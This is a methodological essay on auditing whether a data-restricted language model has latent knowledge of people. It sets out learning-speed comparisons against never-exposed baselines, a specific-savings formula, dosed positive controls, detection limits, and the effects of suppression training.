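Many facts about people can be inferred from other facts. If the training data includes the fact that adults spend a third of their lives asleep, the model can work out that they sleep about eight hours a night. The clues can also be spread across many examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. A model trained on hundreds of stories with bedtimes and alarm clocks could work out how long people sleep, even if none of the stories included that number.

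The best test facts are ones that a model without knowledge of people would have no reason to expect, such as what a nod means, how tall adults are and how long they sleep. Even these can be guessable for a model trained on engineering:

| Untaught fact | What might give it away | A harder question to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nod means "yes" in most countries | There are only two obvious answers | Choose from six meanings, including apology and hunger |
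| Most adults are between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall | The dimensions of doors, seats and control panels | How tall is a typical two-year-old? |
| Most adults sleep seven to nine hours a night | Shift schedules and rules on rest breaks | How long does a newborn baby sleep each day? |

The facts should also be common in ordinary writing and appear there in varied wording, so that a model exposed to such writing would probably have stored them in a usable form. Facts about children suit an engineering model because technical manuals seldom mention them, though a manual for hospital cots would spoil the third question. The auditor should also include conventions and habits, because Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about knowledge of how people think and behave. Knowing how tall people are is evidence of exposure to text about people, but it has little to do with their thinking or behaviour.

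A never-exposed baseline shows how much a model can guess after the same fine-tuning. If the restricted model scores *a* on the untaught facts, the baseline scores *b*, and the restricted model guesses as well as the baseline when it doesn't know an answer, then

share of facts already stored = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

If the restricted model scores 47% and the baseline 32%, the estimate is 15 ÷ 68, or about 22%. With 200 independent facts, the gap between the two scores is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. With 30 facts, the gap is little more than one standard error and could easily be luck.

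Finding 200 independent facts about people will take work. Deeb and Roger cut their biology and cybersecurity set from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlapping and skill-based questions. Most of the discarded questions were probably harmless, but a strict filter was safer than keeping pairs where one answer could be inferred from the other.

### Why the test doesn't work for skills

The test suits factual social tasks much better than structural ones, whose answers follow from the story. Stories about false beliefs share the rule that people miss changes made while they are away. A model that learns this rule from a story about Ana's key can use it to answer a question about Sally's ball that was not in the training. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model could track beliefs before the training. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same limitation with coding, since it is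 hard to divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help a model learn the others.

Testing for facts can't settle the question indirectly either. If a model correctly answers how long newborns sleep, its training data may have included novels, which could also have taught it to track beliefs, but the answer may have come from a medical handbook alone. The observer network in the grid world learned to predict the behavior of agents with false beliefs without any facts about humans, so it would fail every question in the table.

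## Combining the controls and reading the result

Each control tests some of the innocent explanations for a fast learning curve and leaves others open:

| Why the model might learn the social task quickly | Control | Result that supports this explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It learns everything quickly | Unrelated comparison task | It beats the baseline by as much on the unrelated task |
| The task is easy, or the training settings are aggressive | Never-exposed baseline with the same settings | The baseline learns just as fast |
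| The questions contain shortcuts | Labels shuffled within story templates | The model scores nearly as well on the shuffled version |
| It memorises the stories | A random answer for each story | It learns the random answers just as fast |
| It has learned about agents that aren't human | Matched-history control | A copy of the baseline trained on such agents learns just as fast |
| It knows stories about people, but not how people behave | Reversed-rule task | It beats the baseline on the reversed rule too |
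| The examples taught it the answers | Facts left out of the training | It does no better than the baseline on those facts |
| The run was lucky | Repeated runs | Two baselines differ by as much |

The baseline and the unrelated task are the most useful pair of controls because each makes up for the other's main weakness. The baseline may be a slower learner than the restricted model, and comparing the two models on the unrelated task shows how much slower. If the unrelated task is harder than the social one, the difference in how fast the baseline learns them shows by how much.

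### Two models and two tasks

The auditor trains fresh copies of both models on both tasks and counts the steps to threshold, *T*, for each of the four combinations. Specific savings are the savings on the social task that remain after general learning ability has been taken out:

specific savings = 1 − [*T*(restricted, social) ÷ *T*(baseline, social)] ÷ [*T*(restricted, unrelated) ÷ *T*(baseline, unrelated)]

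Suppose the restricted model learns the social task in 300 steps and the baseline takes 400. By the ordinary formula, the savings are 25%. What they mean depends on the unrelated task:

| Task | Restricted model | Baseline | Restricted ÷ baseline | Specific savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social | 300 | 400 | 0.75 | |
| Unrelated, case A | 450 | 600 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 ÷ 0.75 = 0% |
| Unrelated, case B | 570 | 600 | 0.95 | 1 − 0.75 ÷ 0.95 = 21% |

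In case A, the restricted model needs a quarter fewer steps than the baseline whatever the task, so its speed on the social task is not evidence that it knows about people. In case B, it is only slightly faster in general, so general learning speed doesn't explain most of its lead on the social task.

The formula follows from a simple model of learning time. With the training settings held fixed, let

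*T* = *D* ÷ (*G* × *K*)

where *D* and *G* are difficulty and general learning ability, as before, and *K* is now how many times faster the model's knowledge of people makes it learn. *K* is 1 for the baseline, and for either model on the unrelated task. The difficulties and abilities then cancel, leaving specific savings of 1 − 1 ÷ *K*. In case B, knowledge of people would have made the restricted model learn 1.27 times as fast. The two tasks don't have to be equally hard for this to work, and the two models don't have to be equally able.

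### When general ability helps one task more

The cancellation relies on an assumption, which is that general ability speeds up both tasks by the same factor. It is easy to think of ways this could fail. Suppose every task begins with 100 steps in which a model only learns the form of the answers, however able it is. The baseline needs another 300 steps for the social task and another 500 for the unrelated one. A model that knows nothing about people, but learns twice as fast after the first 100 steps, needs 250 steps for the social task and 350 for the unrelated one. Its specific savings are

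1 − (250 ÷ 400) ÷ (350 ÷ 600) = −7%

when they should be zero. An error in this direction could hide a small amount of real knowledge. It would disappear if the baseline took equally long to learn both tasks, so matching their difficulty is still worth the trouble.

The error can also go the other way. Epidemiologists run into this when they correct for hidden differences between patients by looking at an outcome that the treatment can't affect. *Negative controls* works out the bias when there are two hidden causes. Applied to an audit, the calculation uses logarithms of the learning times, which turn the ratios in the formula into differences. Let *a*₁ be the restricted model's lead on the social task that comes from being better at tracking a changing situation, and *a*₂ the lead that comes from being better at reading informal prose. If the unrelated task depends on these abilities *b*₁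 and *b*₂ times as strongly as the social task does, then

error = (1 − *b*₁) × *a*₁ + (1 − *b*₂) × *a*₂

Suppose the two leads are 0.2 and 0.1. Both tasks depend equally on tracking, but the unrelated stories are written like a manual and contain no informal prose, so *b*₂ is zero. The error is then 0.1, and the auditor would report specific savings of about 10% for a model with no knowledge of people.

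The auditor can test the assumption by applying the formula to pairs of never-exposed baselines that differ in size or amount of training. Every pair should give a result near zero, because these baselines have no knowledge of humans. If the larger baselines show specific savings of 15% over the smaller ones, then 21% for the restricted model is much weaker evidence of latent knowledge.

### Adding the reversed rules

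The full design also includes a reversed version of each task, which makes eight learning times. Continuing case B with invented figures:

| Task | Rule | Restricted model | Baseline | Restricted ÷ baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social | True | 300 | 400 | 0.75 |
| Social | Reversed | 540 | 480 | 1.13 |
| Unrelated | True | 570 | 600 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated | Reversed | 684 | 720 | 0.95 |

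Specific savings are 21% on the true social rule and −18% on the reversed one. The restricted model learns faster than expected when people in the stories behave normally and slower than expected when they don't, which is hard to explain unless it already had latent knowledge of people. The reversed version of the unrelated task rules out the possibility that this model is slow to learn surprising rules in general.

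If the restricted model had learned the reversed social rule in 360 steps, its specific savings would have been 21% on both rules. It would have had an advantage with stories about people regardless of how the people behaved. Familiarity with names and kitchens could explain this advantage, although a capable model could also use real knowledge of people to pick the opposite answer.

### Measuring the learning times

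These calculations treat each learning time as a known number, but it depends on many small choices.

**Threshold.** In the experiment with invented facts, Zhou set the threshold at 90% because that was the highest level that at least 70% of a separate set of facts reached with either history. An auditor could choose a threshold in a similar way, using only the baselines, before testing the restricted model. Some runs may never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would make the slower model look faster than it is. Zhou therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that counts such runs as taking longer than the time observed.

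How much each model gains early in training is also worth reporting. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage of having once learned a fact was largest after about two updates and had almost vanished after 16. Averaging the gains at several early points, as Zhou did, keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary point. But gains can mislead when scores are near the ceiling, so neither measure is enough alone.

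If the restricted model starts at 60% accuracy on the social task and the baseline starts at 50%, the steps to threshold will reflect this head start but the early gains won't. This is another reason to report both measures.

A model can start out poorly and still learn quickly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared language models trained on data filtered to remove medical text with one that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning. The unlearned model was initially much worse at predicting medical text. Yet at the largest model size tested, it needed only one-thirteenth as much medical training as the most strictly filtered model to match a model trained on unfiltered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for biology. The unlearned model caught up with the unfiltered one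 in 50 steps, while two filtered models took 325 and 350. The unlearned model's savings were 86% relative to the slower filtered model.

**Learning rate.** *Forgetting in Language Models (2026)* reports that, once the learning rate is low enough, halving it doubles the number of steps a model needs to reach a fixed level. Lowering the rate further should then slow both models by the same factor, which leaves specific savings unchanged and makes the learning times easier to measure. At higher rates, one model may become unstable before the other. Rathi and Radford gave each model the rate at which it caught up in the fewest steps. This is a fair comparison, but the models train at different rates, so an auditor should also compare them at several shared rates, as Lee and colleagues did with their Korean and arithmetic models.

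**Warm-up.** Developers often raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and this can hide much of the difference between two fast learners. Plantinga and colleagues raised it over 1,000 updates when they retrained their speech models on a lost language. If the rate rises steadily over *W* steps, then the first *t* steps are worth only

*t*² ÷ (2 × *W*)

steps at the full rate, as long as the amount a model learns depends on the learning rate times the number of steps. With a warm-up of 1,000 steps, the restricted model's 300 steps on the social task would be worth 45 at the full rate, and the baseline's 400 would be worth 80. Savings at the full rate would therefore be 44% instead of 25%. In case B, the same correction raises specific savings from 21% to 38%.

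Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). Their learning-rate warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, and on their smallest datasets training ended before the warm-up did. Zhou used a constant learning rate, which avoids this problem.

Plantinga and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps and estimated the crossing point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results. For a model that learns in 300 steps, that would give only three points on the curve, so testing every ten steps would be safer.

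The optimiser is the part of the training software that uses the model's errors to change its parameters. Common optimisers, such as Adam, keep running averages of recent changes. If the restricted model's optimiser kept the averages from its original training, they would affect its first updates. Zhou started a new optimiser for every fact and history, and an auditor should do the same for every run.

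**Repeated runs.** Specific savings are calculated from four learning times, so random variation in each one adds to the error. If each time varies by about 10% between runs, one run of each gives a standard error of about 20%, and the result in case B is hardly distinguishable from zero. Four runs of each would reduce the standard error to about 10%, and 16 to about 5%.

The auditor also needs several baselines, because repeating the fine-tuning doesn't capture chance differences between models with the same original training data. Zhou acknowledges a related weakness in that experiment, where the margins of error describe variation between facts within each trained model, and three seeds are too few to show how much the models themselves vary.

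The auditor should decide in advance how large specific savings can be and still count as negligible. This margin has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs, which Zhou's margin was not. If the margin is 10% and the estimate is 5%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −15% to 25%, the result doesn't show whether the model knows about people.

### Known doses of human text

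A result near zero means little unless the test would have detected knowledge that was there. Laboratories check this with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance being tested for. In an audit, the positive controls would be copies of the baseline, each trained on a known amount of human text. The auditor would run the whole test on every copy and measure the specific savings each amount produced.

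*Hubble (2025)* trained pairs of language models for studying memorisation, one on standard data and the other on the same data with extra passages inserted a known number of times. It kept the order and content of the remaining data as similar as possible, and removed any documents from the original data that matched the inserted passages. An auditor should likewise make sure that the dosed copies differ from the baseline only in the dose.

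Each dose of human text needs its own copy of the baseline model. *Unmasking the Secret Code (2026)* describes experiments with canaries, made-up codes that researchers plant in training data to see how well a model memorises them. Codes that appeared two or four times left a stronger trace when the same model had also trained on codes that appeared up to 64 times. Codes placed later in training also left a stronger trace. Adding the human text at the end of the baseline's training would take little compute, but it could make the test look more sensitive than it is to text that leaked in early.

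The results might look like this:

| Dose of human text | Specific savings |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| 1 million tokens | 4% |
| 10 million tokens | 12% |
| 100 million tokens | 21% |
| 1 billion tokens | 35% |

The auditor can work out a detection limit from these copies in the same way as a medical laboratory. In *Analytical Validation and Preliminary Clinical Evaluation of Plasma Carboxylesterase 1*, researchers testing a blood marker for fatty liver measured 16 blank samples and 20 with a low concentration of the marker. They then used two standard formulas, in which SD is the standard deviation:

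limit of blank = average of the blanks + 1.645 × SD of the blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of the low-concentration samples

If the results are normally distributed, a blank exceeds the limit of blank 5% of the time, and a sample at the limit of detection falls below the limit of blank 5% of the time.

In an audit, the blanks are extra baselines with no dose. Suppose their specific savings average zero with a standard deviation of 5%, and those of the low-dose copies have a standard deviation of 6%. The limit of blank is then 8.2% and the limit of detection is 18.1%. In the invented table, the limit of detection corresponds to about 50 million tokens, so a result near zero would show that the restricted model probably knows less about people than a model could learn from 50 million tokens of human text, but not that it knows nothing.

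Detecting knowledge is also easier than measuring it. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* distinguishes the limit of detection from the limit of quantification, the smallest amount a test can measure reliably. For the blood marker, the researchers initially estimated the limit of quantification as ten standard deviations above the average blank. By that standard, the auditor would need specific savings of 50% before relying much on an estimated dose. The 21% in case B would be good evidence that the restricted model had some knowledge of people, but only a rough guide to how much.

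### Knowledge as an amount of data

Hernandez and colleagues introduced the idea of expressing what a model has gained from earlier training as an equivalent amount of data. They trained some models only on Python code, and others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. They defined the "effective data transferred" as the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to do as well as the fine-tuned one. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, training on English was equivalent to roughly 300 million characters of Python, about 1,000 times the amount used for fine-tuning.

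A large amount of effective data therefore doesn't show that a model has seen the subject before. Most of what the English text provided was presumably general ability, such as handling names, repetition and nested structure. So the auditor should give the doses to copies of the never-exposed baseline, which already have that ability, and not to a randomly initialized network.

Hernandez and colleagues wondered whether their English text contained some Python. Before fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. So they added that much real Python to the text. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python, the effective amount should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the original effect had come from English.

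The experiment is a good example of adding a known dose, but it doesn't rule out that a leak caused the original effect. Adding 0.3% Python raised the effective amount by 3.5 times its original value. If the effect was proportional to the dose, a leak of less than 0.09% could have produced the whole original effect, with the English text making each character of Python several times more effective. An auditor has to allow for the same possibility, because a very small leak of human text might have a large effect on a capable model.

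*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer (2024)* builds on this work but estimates a different quantity, the transfer gap, which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be after unlimited pretraining. Knowing this gap would be useful for an audit because, if it were large between technical text and social tasks, no amount of technical training could explain very fast learning on those tasks.

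Shilov and colleagues came closer to the calibration an auditor needs. They trained small models on English children's stories with different amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. They used these results to assess a new training method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to a few parameters, which developers then delete. One model trained this way had seen 144 million tokens of Spanish that nobody had labelled as unwanted. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many.

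Rathi and Radford used computation as their unit instead. After the strictest filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the difference was about 30 times. Both studies measured what models could predict before any fine-tuning. Such measurements could miss latent knowledge, so an auditor would need to build the same kind of scale from specific savings.

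### Why slow learning doesn't prove ignorance

The dosed copies show how knowledge of people affects learning speed when nothing has interfered with that knowledge. In a restricted model, later training may have interfered with it. For example, the developers may have trained the model on general text first and then on engineering alone for a long time, or trained it to avoid the subject of people.

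Luo and colleagues' work with an artificial grammar shows what such training can do. A tree of rules with four levels generates each sequence. The rules at each level replace every symbol with two, so one hidden symbol at the top becomes a sequence of 16. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions. A network learned all six over a million steps and then trained on sequences that used only three.

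The network soon stopped producing the other three, but its internal states continued to represent all six as equivalent for orders of magnitude longer. Luo and colleagues traced the two changes to different causes. The new training consistently lowered the probability of the missing rules, so the time this took was inversely proportional to the learning rate. The internal states deteriorated because random noise in the updates accumulated, which took time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, a network would take about ten times as long to stop showing the knowledge and about 100 times as long to lose it. Training at a low learning rate could thus let a model keep knowledge for a very long time after it stops showing it.

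Luo and colleagues then retrained the network on the full grammar, starting from different points in the restricted training. Normally half of the rules in its output would be ones that the restricted training had left out. They counted the steps until the share reached 45%, and compared this with the time a randomly initialised network took:

| Level of the rules | Retrained after suppression, while the internal states were largely intact | Retrained from the latest point |
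| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (top) | Faster than the new network, by the largest factor | Faster |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| 1 (bottom) | Slower | Slower |

The longer the restricted training had lasted, the longer relearning took. The slowdown began while a simple classifier could still read the suppressed rules from the network's internal states almost perfectly, so lost knowledge can't be the only reason. Luo and colleagues think the network also had more suppression to undo as restricted training went on. The result comes from a single network. A network trained on the three retained expansions but never exposed to the suppressed rules would have been a better baseline than a random one.

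They did use such a baseline in an experiment with real languages. They trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents that switched between English and French, then on English alone. After 100 steps of English, it could relearn French almost immediately, but after 1,000 or more it took nearly as long as a model that had only ever learned English. By then, the preceding French sentences hardly helped it predict the next one, so it had probably lost much of its French. In the grammar experiment, though, relearning slowed before the knowledge was lost, so an auditor who has only a learning curve can't tell whether a model that relearns slowly has lost the knowledge or still has it.

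The advantage doesn't always fade this way. In Zhou's experiment it stayed at 0.18 to 0.21 nats when retraining began 50 to 250 steps into the stream of new facts, even though the model's memory of the old facts weakened and partly recovered during that time.

Suppression can also push specific savings below zero. Suppose the restricted model takes 500 steps on the social task instead of 300, and the other three times are as in case B. Its specific savings are then 1 − (500 ÷ 400) ÷ (570 ÷ 600), or −32%. A model that had never learned anything about people would have nothing to unlearn, so its specific savings should be near zero. A strongly negative result is therefore a reason to ask what the developers trained the model to do.

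A mixture of the two effects is harder to notice. In the grammar experiment, the same network learned some rules faster than a new one and others more slowly. If a restricted model were 20% faster than expected on questions about embarrassment and 20% slower on false beliefs, the differences would cancel in the average, and the model would appear to know nothing about people. The auditor should therefore report each kind of task separately.

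Earlier training can also make a model learn more slowly without suppressing anything specific. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with plenty of Python data, their smallest models did worse if they had first been trained on English. They called this ossification and did not investigate whether different training settings would fix it. If ossification affected the restricted model generally, it would also slow learning on the unrelated task, and the formula would correct for it.

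The best safeguard against a misleading null result is to put the dosed copies through the same later training as the restricted model. If the developers finished with 100,000 steps of engineering text, each copy should get its dose of human text first and then the same 100,000 steps at the same learning rate. The auditor can then recalculate the detection limit, which will probably be higher. If even the copy with a billion tokens of human text shows no savings, a null result for the restricted model is uninformative. If the developers still have a version saved from before the later training, the auditor should test that as well.
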